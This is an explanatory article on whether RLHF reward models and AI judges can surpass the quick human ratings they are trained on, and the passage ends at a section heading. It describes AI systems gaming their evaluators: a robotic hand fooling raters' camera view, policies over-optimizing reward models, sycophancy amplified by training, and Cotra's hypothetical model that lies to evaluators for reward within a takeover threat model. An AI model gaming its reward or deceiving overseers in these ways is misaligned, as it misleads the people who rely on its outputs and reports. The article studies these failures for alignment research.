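# Can reward models and AI judges exceed the quick human ratings they learn from?

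## How quick human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People look at two outputs and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their picks, and training then pushes the system toward outputs that the second network scores highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language models, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of post-training, the set of techniques that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. He says RLHF mostly supplies style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

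Developers ask people to rate answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one, but they stop fairly soon because of the cost. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach a simulated robot things like a backflip, which a person can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or define. Their systems needed far more practice than any person could watch, so contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, averaging three to five seconds per pair. A network trained on those answers then scored everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough for the backflip. So nearly all the scores that shaped the final behavior came from the network, for outputs that no person had looked at.

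### One comparison, from click to policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In one example, a twenty-year-old asks for tips because he has his first proper date the next day. He is nervous, and he and the girl will cycle to the beach. In one model's summary, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring and do. In another model's summary, this is his first ever date, they are cycling to the beach, and he is a bit nervous and excited.

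Suppose a rater reads the post and both summaries and picks one. The instructions from Stiennon and colleagues put most weight on whether a summary represents the post well, then on clarity, then on accuracy, and the rater marks their confidence on a nine-point scale. Most people would probably pick the second summary. They might do so because it covers more of the post, or because it is a little longer and warmer, but the database entry is the same either way. The team reported that its training set took thousands of hours of labor, which comes to a few minutes for each of the 64,832 comparisons it released.

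A quick rating like this is a human judgment of a model's output made under a short time limit, usually seconds to minutes. The deliberate verdict is the judgment that the same person, or a better-qualified one, would reach with ample time, sources and expertise. The two hardly differ for the beach date, but they may differ a good deal for a long computer program or an answer about drug interactions.

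To turn the clicks into a training signal, engineers take a language model and give it a new last layer that puts out a single number. For an output A, that number is the reward, r(A). The link between rewards and clicks is an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. The sigmoid function, σ, converts this difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players is used to estimate who will win.

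Fitting the network means finding scores that make the recorded clicks as unsurprising as possible. The quantity that training lowers is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all comparisons. If the network already scored the rater's choice one point higher, the loss for that pair is about 0.31. If it had the pair the wrong way round by one point, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the network is larger. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data average zero.

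Ranking several answers at once yields more comparisons for each answer read. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the formula with the "true reward" of each output inside the sigmoid. This assumes that raters respond to true quality but make random slips, which become rarer as the gap in quality widens. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous, so they also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. Both assumptions allow for noise, meaning errors that differ from rater to rater, but not for a mistake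 that most raters make in the same direction. The scores that best fit the raters' choices will contain any such shared mistake.

The last step trains the policy, which is the field's name for the model whose outputs receive the scores. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters have no part in this loop, though developers can go back to them for fresh comparisons and repeat the whole process. Stiennon and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each score:

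R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The fraction compares the answer's probability under the current policy (π_RL) with its probability under the model that training started from (π_SFT), and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from that model. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since there is much less reason to trust its scores on text further from that.

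### What can stand in for the rater

The network described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs a single number with no explanation. It is the kind of model that learns most directly from the raters' clicks.

A prompted AI judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the question, the answer and the scoring criteria, and replies with a grade or a choice. It does not need to be trained on quick human ratings to do this, but the underlying model has usually been through RLHF, so those ratings can still influence it indirectly.

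A reasoning judge writes an analysis before it gives its score or choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contrasts these judges with conventional Bradley-Terry reward models, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers moved from prompting reasoning judges to training them by reinforcement learning.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test, a comparison with a known answer or a proof checker. Where such a check exists, it has a large advantage because the score doesn't depend on human opinion of the output. Lambert calls training on verifiable rewards the newest type of post-training, and it is now standard alongside RLHF.

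### Three ways to exceed a rater

Whether a reward model or AI judge can exceed the ratings it learned from depends on what "exceed" means, and people who argue about it often define the word differently.

In the weakest sense, a judge exceeds its raters if it agrees with the deliberate verdict more often than a single quick rater does. On a subset of their data, Stiennon and colleagues found that one labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and that the most common answer among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The group did better because some of its members' errors cancelled out. A reward model fitted to tens of thousands of quick ratings pools judgments in a similar way, so it could in principle outperform each person who supplied them.

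The usual accuracy figures don't settle whether a reward model exceeds the quick ratings it learned from, because they measure agreement with such ratings. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers they had not seen 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would. But a judge that always matched the verdict people would reach after deliberation would be marked wrong on this test whenever a labeler made a mistake.

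Researchers rarely have a carefully considered verdict to check quick ratings against, so they use substitutes such as their own opinion. In the summarization project, two researchers judging separately agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that increase may be colleagues deferring to each other, but it is still a reason to think that many of these pairs had a settled answer that a first reading often missed.

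A more demanding sense of "exceed" is being right where most quick raters are wrong. Pooling ratings doesn't help here, because if most raters miss the same error, the majority vote repeats it. The judge needs something the ratings didn't contain, such as knowledge of the subject or a way to check a claim against its source. A judge can also do worse than its raters. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether reward models preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time.

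The last sense is that the judge stays accurate when a policy is trained against it. A test set contains only outputs that someone happened to collect, whereas training searches for outputs with high scores and is likely to find any type of bad answer that the judge overrates. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model. Labelers preferred the summaries after light training, but further training made the summaries worse while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

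A judge can pass the first of these tests and fail the other two. It could also be right where the majority is wrong on a fixed set of answers, but still be exploited by a policy that has had long enough to search for its mistakes. Much of the apparent disagreement in this area comes from people offering evidence for one sense of "exceed" as evidence for another.

### Where the question comes from

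Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, later wrote the LessWrong essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In its first half, he argues that machine learning will increase our ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could gradually lead to a bad outcome without any obvious moment of disaster.

Christiano gives the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for words that will persuade him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice can't use these methods, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. He also points out that reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing what they know, and that lowering reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Easily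 measured goals have always had an advantage, and he argues that machine learning widens it because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever improves the measurement. He expects people to notice some of the failures and patch the measures, until the system becomes too complicated for them to follow.

Most of the essay concerns companies, police forces and legislatures, and human raters appear only in the discussion beneath it. There Christiano considers systems trained to do whatever is predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He thinks this would probably prevent crude disasters such as machines killing people. His worry is that when things have gone wrong in some deeper way, "those videos still look fine". That is the RLHF problem in miniature: the rating is the measurable goal, and the deliberate verdict is what people wanted from it. (He was not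 predicting doom, incidentally. His median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.)

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found this half of the essay nebulous and restated it in five steps:

1. Easy-to-measure goals are already easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones.
2. Machine learning is "differentially good" at pursuing the easy ones.
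3. People will therefore design measurable proxies for what they care about and deploy AI systems that optimize them.
4. They will give those systems more and more influence.
5. Eventually the proxies come apart from the real goals, and by then people can no longer take the influence back.

Clarke was interested in the final step, and in why people would be unable to reverse course. The dispute about reward models and AI judges concerns the second step, which Clarke says holds if nobody has found a satisfactory technical way to make AI systems try to do what people intend. A judge that only reproduced quick ratings would be a good example of this step, but one that tracked the deliberate verdict, and kept tracking it under training, would remove much of the reason to believe it.

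Optimizing a flawed measure may not always leave people worse off. Clarke gave biased predictive policing as an example of a bad proxy that persists. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, responded by asking whether people would, on reflection, really choose higher crime and costs with only human bias over lower crime and costs with algorithmic bias. Clarke agreed with the point but added that such a system may also become entrenched through use.

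There are broadly three positions on whether a reward model or AI judge can surpass the ratings it learns from. The first is that a judge inherits its raters' blind spots, because it learns to predict quick ratings, which favor whatever is quick to check, and training a policy against the judge then enlarges the error. The second is that a judge can surpass its raters, because a capable model may already have knowledge that they lacked the time or skill to apply, and their ratings need only point it in roughly the right direction. The third is that the gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals is closing, as automatic checks, criteria written by experts and AI assistance for raters make more kinds of work measurable.

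## The case that a judge inherits its raters' blind spots

The first position rests on three premises. Quick raters share some mistakes. A reward model trained on their ratings learns those mistakes, however many ratings it gets. A policy trained against that reward model then writes more answers that fool raters. If all three hold, more quick ratings make a judge better at predicting quick raters, but no closer to the deliberate verdict in cases that most quick raters get wrong. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes this claim about one shared mistake, raters' preference for answers that agree with the user: "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem." The paper argues for the claim but does not test it experimentally.

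### Noise and shared bias

Two kinds of error can separate a quick rating from the deliberate verdict, which is close to what Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, calls a slow judgment. For a pair of answers A and B, let d be A's lead according to the deliberate verdict, b the error that quick raters share on this pair, and e the error of one rater on one occasion. The rater picks A when

d + b + e > 0

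A misclick or a skipped line belongs in e. If B is longer and sounds more confident than A, and most people in a hurry take that as a sign of quality, the effect belongs in b and counts against A.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) mentions an extreme case in which people rated how well a robotic hand grasped an object, but saw only flat renderings of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on screen this looked the same as reaching for it. More raters would not have helped, since they would all have seen the same flat picture. The survey also lists more ordinary causes of shared mistakes, such as common misconceptions and task constraints that lead annotators to prefer evasive answers.

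Raters can share an error without influencing one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions may shift what raters prefer. If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, they add noise, which averaging over more labels reduces. If the conditions keep pushing judgments in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift, even when each rater works alone. The paper doesn't show that such a shift occurs, but its distinction between independent noise and a consistent shift applies to shared errors from any cause.

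### Why averaging keeps the bias

Take a single pair, and suppose that a share p of quick raters would pick A. If the reward model puts A ahead of B by a gap g = r(A) − r(B), its average loss on this pair is

L(g) = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this curve is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. Solving for the gap gives

g = log(p / (1 − p))

The best-fitting gap between the scores for A and B is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. If 80% of quick raters would pick A, the gap is 1.39. If they split evenly, it is zero, and if only 30% would pick A, it is −0.85, which puts B ahead. The formula does not include true quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of an answer the annotator was using.

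Now put the two kinds of error back in. The Bradley-Terry formula amounts to assuming that e follows a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution. On that assumption p = σ(d + b), and so the fitted gap is simply

g = d + b

The raters' individual errors cancel out, but their shared bias remains at full size. Noisier raters split more evenly, which makes the gaps between answers smaller, but noise can't reverse the order of two answers.

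Experiments with artificial noise support the first half of this claim. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of a reward model's training labels with random ones, and the model still scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, close to its score with clean labels. It scored 0.757 with half the labels random and performed at about chance with all of them random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend from the clean data persisted, but the fit was slightly looser, which may mean that it takes more samples to average out the noise.

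*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that a "systematic shift" in the labels did little damage. This doesn't count much against the second half, because the paper treats these shifts as calibration errors, and a rater can misjudge how much better A is while still picking A. The bias that matters here changes which answer the rater picks. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a result similar to the log-odds formula for one such bias: a single measure of bias in the rater population determines whether the learned reward favors agreeing with a user's false belief over correcting it.

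### An example with trap pairs

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect on a judge's accuracy. Suppose 80% of pairs are ordinary, and quick raters choose the better answer in them 80% of the time. The other 20% are traps, in which the worse answer looks better (such as a fluent proof with a hidden error next to a clumsy proof that works), and raters choose correctly only 30% of the time. A single rater is then right on 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of all pairs.

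A reward model that fits these raters perfectly scores the better answer 1.39 higher than the worse one in ordinary pairs and 0.85 lower in traps. It therefore always picks the answer that most raters prefer, which makes it right in every ordinary pair and wrong in every trap.

| | Ordinary pairs | Trap pairs | All pairs, 20% traps | All pairs, 60% traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quick rater | 80% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
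| Fitted reward model | 100% | 0% | 80% | 40% |

With the original mix, the model beats the rater by ten points entirely by removing noise, so it exceeds its raters in the weakest sense. On the traps it does worse than any single rater, because averaging also removes the correct ratings of the lucky or careful minority. A majority vote among three raters already has this effect and is right on only 22% of traps. The model and the rater are equally accurate when traps make up 40% of the pairs, and the rater is more accurate when the share is higher.

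The usual test, which measures accuracy on fresh quick ratings, would favor the wrong judge here. The fitted model scores 78%, while a judge that always gave the deliberate verdict would score 70%.

The rise from 20% traps to 60% is also invented, but there is reason to expect a rise. Shapira and colleagues use the standard result that the policy that maximizes the previous section's penalized reward multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). In a trap the worse answer scores 0.85 higher, so with β = 1 its odds relative to the better answer rise by a factor of 2.3. With β = 0.1, a weaker penalty, they rise by a factor of about 4,800. A starting model that wrote the worse answer once for every thousand better ones would then write it nearly five times as often as the better one.

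That is the endpoint of ideal training, which real training may never reach. Experiments on over-optimization can show how far real training goes. Shapira and colleagues also stress that optimization amplifies an existing tendency rather than creating one. If the starting model never writes the bad answer, training can't make that answer more common.

### The human simulator

So far the argument has treated the reward model as a curve fitted to the raters' choices. But even a more capable model, one that could work out which answer was really better, might still inherit the raters' blind spots. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center.

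They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a plan is carried out, and people judge from the forecast whether the diamond is safe. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. Yet the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have forecast the picture. The natural remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using human answers as training data.

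This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. A human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give identical answers when people judge correctly, but when people make a mistake, only the human simulator matches the label, so training favors it.

On the trap pairs, a judge that imitates the raters has an average loss of 0.61, while one that favors the better answer as strongly as it does in ordinary pairs has an average loss of 1.19. Training reduces the average loss over the whole dataset, which is 0.52 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second. If the second judge instead gave the two answers in every trap pair equal odds, its loss on those pairs would be 0.69, still higher than the first judge's.

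However, Christiano, Cotra and Xu did not consider such errors the main obstacle. They thought developers had promising ways to remove or tolerate them, such as penalizing only the answers that a person is confident are wrong, asking an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the data points that influence the reporter most. They estimated that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn, it can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, and they suggested that a rate of one in a billion might be achievable with enough care. Quick ratings are far less accurate. In the invented example, most raters are wrong on one pair in five. The real figure could be much lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower to be tolerable.

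Their deeper worry was that even with flawless data, the two reporters would have the same loss. The outcome would then depend on the training procedure's inductive bias, the kind of solution it tends to find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one attempt to break the tie by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator could get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the stories that fit the video.

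Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, later applied the argument to the policy in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a very capable model called Alex, whose reward comes largely from human evaluators. Whenever the evaluators are wrong and Alex has the right answer, it earns less reward for honesty than for telling them what they believe. In her example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex finds out that the Earth goes round the Sun. More thoughtful evaluators who took longer would eliminate many of these cases, but Alex would then have an incentive to find the mistakes they still made. In her view, honesty can at best earn as much reward as dishonesty, and only if the training data contain no case in which Alex could see that a lie would earn more.

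One objection, made on LessWrong under *Article review: Discovering latent knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)*, is that misgraded rewards don't by themselves show that training will produce a policy that exploits them. Rewards strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior, and a policy is never rewarded for a lie it doesn't try. Cotra had heard similar arguments for expecting training to favor honest strategies, and replied that it is risky to bet on deep learning being strong enough to produce such a model but too weak to find a strategy that reliably gets more reward. The objection seems to weaken her version of the argument. It applies less to the reward model, because every misjudged pair in the dataset enters the loss directly, without having to be discovered by trial.

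Casper and colleagues class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning developers could address them without abandoning RLHF. They class two other problems as fundamental. One is that people can't judge difficult work well even with plenty of time. In a study they cite, evaluators of summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. The other is that a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people approve of. So some of the shared bias in quick ratings would probably remain if raters had more time, and they would need expertise or help to remove it.

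The survey also gives an example in which comparisons favor the worse action. Action A is always worth 1, and raters always recognize this. Action B is worth 10, but raters recognize its value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth nothing. They therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and the log-odds formula puts A ahead by 0.41. If they had given numerical ratings instead, B would have averaged 4 and A would have averaged 1.

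### Where the premises could fail

The log-odds result assumes unlimited data and a network that can give every pair its ideal score gap. Real reward models train on tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, with most pairs rated only once or a few times, so they average over pairs that the network treats as similar. They also have to give each answer one score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no three scores can reproduce that. The same paper notes that pairwise choices don't reveal what types of rater produced them. If 30% of raters spotted every trap and 70% spotted none, the totals would look the same as if every rater had a 30% chance of spotting each one, so a model trained only on the totals can't learn to give the careful group more weight.

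None of this gives much support to the opposing view, because a compromise between biased majorities is still biased. Limited capacity would help a model avoid the bias only if the bias were harder to learn than quality, but features like length are among the easiest to detect in a text. Casper and colleagues add that a reward model can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels.

Much more depends on whether the network can predict the raters' errors from the text. If it can recognize the better answer but cannot detect which pairs are traps, it has to treat all pairs alike. The better answer wins 70% of the ratings overall, so the best single gap is 0.85 in its favor, and the model is right on every pair, including the traps. In effect, the shared bias has become noise. If instead the network can tell which answer looks better but not which one is better, it will follow appearances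 and be right on 80% of pairs, as before.

Real networks presumably fall between these cases. Surface qualities are visible by definition, so a network should have little trouble detecting them, and measured biases of reward models suggest that it often does. This supports the first position, but learning to spot the traps lowers the average loss in the example only from 0.61 to 0.52. If real traps are rarer or more varied than those in the example, the gain will be smaller, and a network with limited data may never learn the exception.

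The remaining assumption, that the judge has no other source of knowledge, is literally false, because developers normally build a reward model from a language model already trained on a great deal of text. But the human-simulator argument still holds as long as nothing in training rewards the judge for using that knowledge when raters would disagree. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) tries to get around this by looking for patterns in a model's internal activations that point to the truth even when its output is false.

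Developers can also mix in better ratings. In a pilot with 500 questions for each of two tasks, Evans held the total cost of human work fixed and found that a mix of quick and slower judgments predicted the final answers better than a set made up mostly of the quickest ones. But simply pooling the two kinds may require many careful ratings. In the trap example, always-correct ratings would have to make up about 29% of the ratings on trap pairs before the fitted model favored the better answer. Developers could use fewer if they gave the careful ratings more weight or aimed them at the traps, but aiming them would require a way to find the traps.

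The argument only partly applies to a prompted AI judge, because nobody has fitted its verdicts to quick ratings pair by pair. The log-odds formula therefore doesn't show how strongly such ratings influence it.

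## The case that a judge can outgrow its raters

People who think a judge can outgrow its raters can still accept that most quick raters share some mistakes. They give three reasons why a judge trained on those ratings need not repeat those mistakes. Pooling many ratings cancels some errors. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, may have given the judge a concept of a correct answer. And some mistakes may be harder for a network to learn than the rule behind the raters' correct choices.

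### Pooling many ratings

Suppose each rater picks the better answer 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two of three raters are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. Adding more raters makes the majority more accurate. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate at the same rate.

| Raters voting | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
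|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Few pairs ever get 101 ratings, but thousands of single ratings of similar pairs can do much the same work.

The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If a share ρ of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, averaging the scores of n raters reduces error only as much as averaging the scores of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred raters are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and a million are still equivalent to fewer than five. So pooling brings a judge up to the collective opinion of quick raters, and exceeding that opinion requires something besides pooling.

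### Concepts the model already has

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model that can write complicated code should also know, in some sense, whether the code does what the user asked. If so, raters only have to elicit what the model already knows about good code, not teach it, and flawed ratings may be good enough for that.

As a rough illustration, suppose pretraining has left the model with 1,000 concepts, one of which is correctness, and training only has to find the concept that best matches the ratings. Correctness matches 70% of them, and each of the other 999 concepts matches 50%, as a coin toss would. Three hundred ratings would then nearly always single out correctness, even though 30% of them are wrong. The judge would apply the concept everywhere, including to the pairs that its raters got wrong.

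To study this, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small language models in place of human raters. Researchers call the weaker supervisor the teacher and the model that learns from its labels the student. When the student does better than the teacher, they call it weak-to-strong generalization. In the experiments, students usually beat their teachers, though by much less in reward modeling than in most other tasks.

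The arithmetic is weak because it treats the other 999 concepts as irrelevant. A model pretrained on much of the internet has also learned simple concepts such as answer length, authoritative tone and what people tend to approve of, and these match quick ratings far more often than a coin toss would. In the trap-pair example, appearances matched 78% of ratings and correctness 70%, so a few hundred ratings would show that appearances fit better. The argument would be right that the ratings elicit a pretrained concept, but that concept would be appearances rather than correctness.

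Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate the human-simulator problem. Their student models weren't pretrained to imitate small language models, whereas ordinary pretraining gives a model a lot of practice at imitating people.

A defender can reply that a model doesn't always learn the best-fitting concept. With limited training time and data, it may learn one that fits slightly worse but is more salient, meaning roughly that the model represents it prominently and can use it with little change. But Burns and colleagues say that how best to define salience is an open question, and correctness isn't obviously more salient than length.

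They also tried adding a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. The human-simulator argument assumed that nothing in training rewards a judge for departing from its raters, but this term does. However, it reinforces whatever the student already favors, so it would strengthen a preference for confident prose as readily as one for true statements.

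Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of the elicitation idea for reward models. In their mathematical model, an answer is a list of d numbers, and the true reward is a sum of parts, each of which depends on how far the answer lies along one particular direction. Pretraining has narrowed the direction for the task at hand to a smaller space of s dimensions. They prove that the student can then find the direction by training on a weak teacher's scores, using on the order of s^(3/2) examples, however large d is. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without the narrowing from pretraining, a learner would need at least on the order of 10,000.

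This explains how a student could learn so much from so few labels, but it gives less support to the claim that a student can correct its teacher. The proof assumes that the teacher points very nearly in the right direction, and the teacher's error limits how accurate the student is guaranteed to be. If quick ratings pointed somewhere between "correct" and "sounds correct", the proof would give no reason to expect the student to move back toward "correct".

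### Mistakes that a student can't fit

The third reason doesn't require the student to prefer the truth. It requires only that the student be unable to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove the cleanest result of this kind:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Error here is the average squared difference from the true scores, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the teacher's. So the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

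The proof is geometric. It represents every possible way of scoring answers as a point in space, with two points far apart if their scores differ a lot. The student can reach only some of these points. The theorem assumes that the true scoring is one of them and that they form a convex region, meaning that a blend of any two reachable scorings is also reachable. The teacher can be at any point, reachable or not. Training takes the student to the reachable point nearest to the teacher.

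The teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle, and its angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the student toward the truth would also bring it closer to the teacher. Convexity makes that step available, so the student could not have been at the point nearest the teacher. When a triangle has an angle of 90 degrees or more, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, with equality at 90 degrees (Pythagoras's theorem). Here the opposite side runs from teacher to truth, and its square is the teacher's error.

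In a small example, answers are either correct or wrong and either long or short, and the four combinations are equally common. A correct answer deserves 4 points and a wrong one 0, whatever its length. The raters like length, but only in correct answers. The student can add points for correctness and for length, but it can't make the length bonus depend on correctness.

| Answer | True score | Raters' score | Student's best fit to the raters |
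|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct, short | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The raters' error is (2² + 2² + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. On every answer, the student's score is one point away from the raters' score and one point away from the true score, so its misfit and its error are both 1. Its error is half the raters', although it was trained without any true scores.

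But the student has removed only the part of the mistake that it couldn't express. It still gives a bonus for length, and it now gives that bonus to wrong answers too, which the raters had scored perfectly. A short correct answer should beat a long wrong one by 4 points, but it wins by only 2 in both the raters' scores and the student's. The student is therefore no more accurate than the raters in the comparison where length is most misleading. If the student could also have made the bonus depend on correctness, it would have matched the raters' scores exactly and so would not have improved on them.

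A developer who sees a reward model disagree with its raters can't tell from that alone which is right. When Charikar and colleagues trained the worse model on the better one's labels, the misfit between the two measured how much accuracy the student lost. The guarantee also requires that the student be able to represent the truth, or come close to it. A second version of the theorem allows for a small gap and a limited number of labels, but adds some error terms.

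The original theorem also covers only squared error, not the loss that reward models normally use to learn from raters' choices. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a wide family of losses, including the usual one for classification. The convexity assumption is harder to meet. It holds if training adjusts only a network's last layer, but generally not if training adjusts the whole network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this assumption by analyzing blends of several students, with an error term that shrinks as more students are added.

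### When a student corrects labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask when a student will correct its teacher's labels. Their theory is especially relevant here because the teacher gives the same input the same wrong label every time, as raters with a shared bias would, rather than making random errors.

Their central idea is that a mislabeled example may have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text. They call this property expansion. If the student tends to give neighbors the same label, it can't copy the teacher's mistake without also getting the neighbors wrong, and training penalizes it for those. For a student that always treats neighbors alike, and subject to some further conditions, the result is

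student's error rate ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

where D is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, α is the teacher's error rate and c measures the expansion. A value of c means that any sizable fraction of the correctly labeled examples has neighbors among at least c times that fraction of the mislabeled ones. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student disagrees with it 20% of the time and c is 0.9, the student is wrong at most 13% of the time. Without any expansion, the formula would allow an error rate of 40%.

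Lang and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. Their teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and leaves the review unlabelled if the counts are equal. A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student built on a pretrained model of sentence meaning can't easily do that, because it represents a review and its paraphrase similarly. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and this student at most 4% of the time over five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student slightly more often, up to 35%. The measured expansion was much lower for positive reviews, and the theory had correctly predicted that correction might fail there.

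An example closer to human ratings is a fluent proof that contains an error but that most quick raters accept. If the same proof in clumsy prose would make them suspicious enough to find the error, the fluent version has a correctly labeled neighbor, and a judge that groups proofs by content will tend to reject both. But a judge that groups them by style will put the fluent proof with other fluent proofs, most of which are fine, and accept it. The theorem can therefore support either side, depending on what the judge treats as similar.

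Neighbors can also help a student learn things its teacher doesn't know. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the work of Lang and colleagues and argues that "overlap" examples make correction possible. These contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher uses, and a hard one, which only the student can learn. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) compare the two patterns to a dog's face and its tail. The teacher recognizes faces, so it correctly labels pictures that show both. The student learns from these pictures that tails also mean "dog", and can then recognize a dog from its tail alone. Oh, Song and Yun prove that the student can reach almost zero error if it has enough data and enough of that data contains both patterns.

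In their model, however, the teacher's labels are no better than random guesses on pictures that show only the hard pattern. Such labels teach the student nothing, but they don't mislead it either. When a quick rater has to choose between a fluent wrong answer and a clumsy right one, the easy pattern, fluency, favors the wrong answer, so the rater's errors aren't random.

### Why more ratings can hurt

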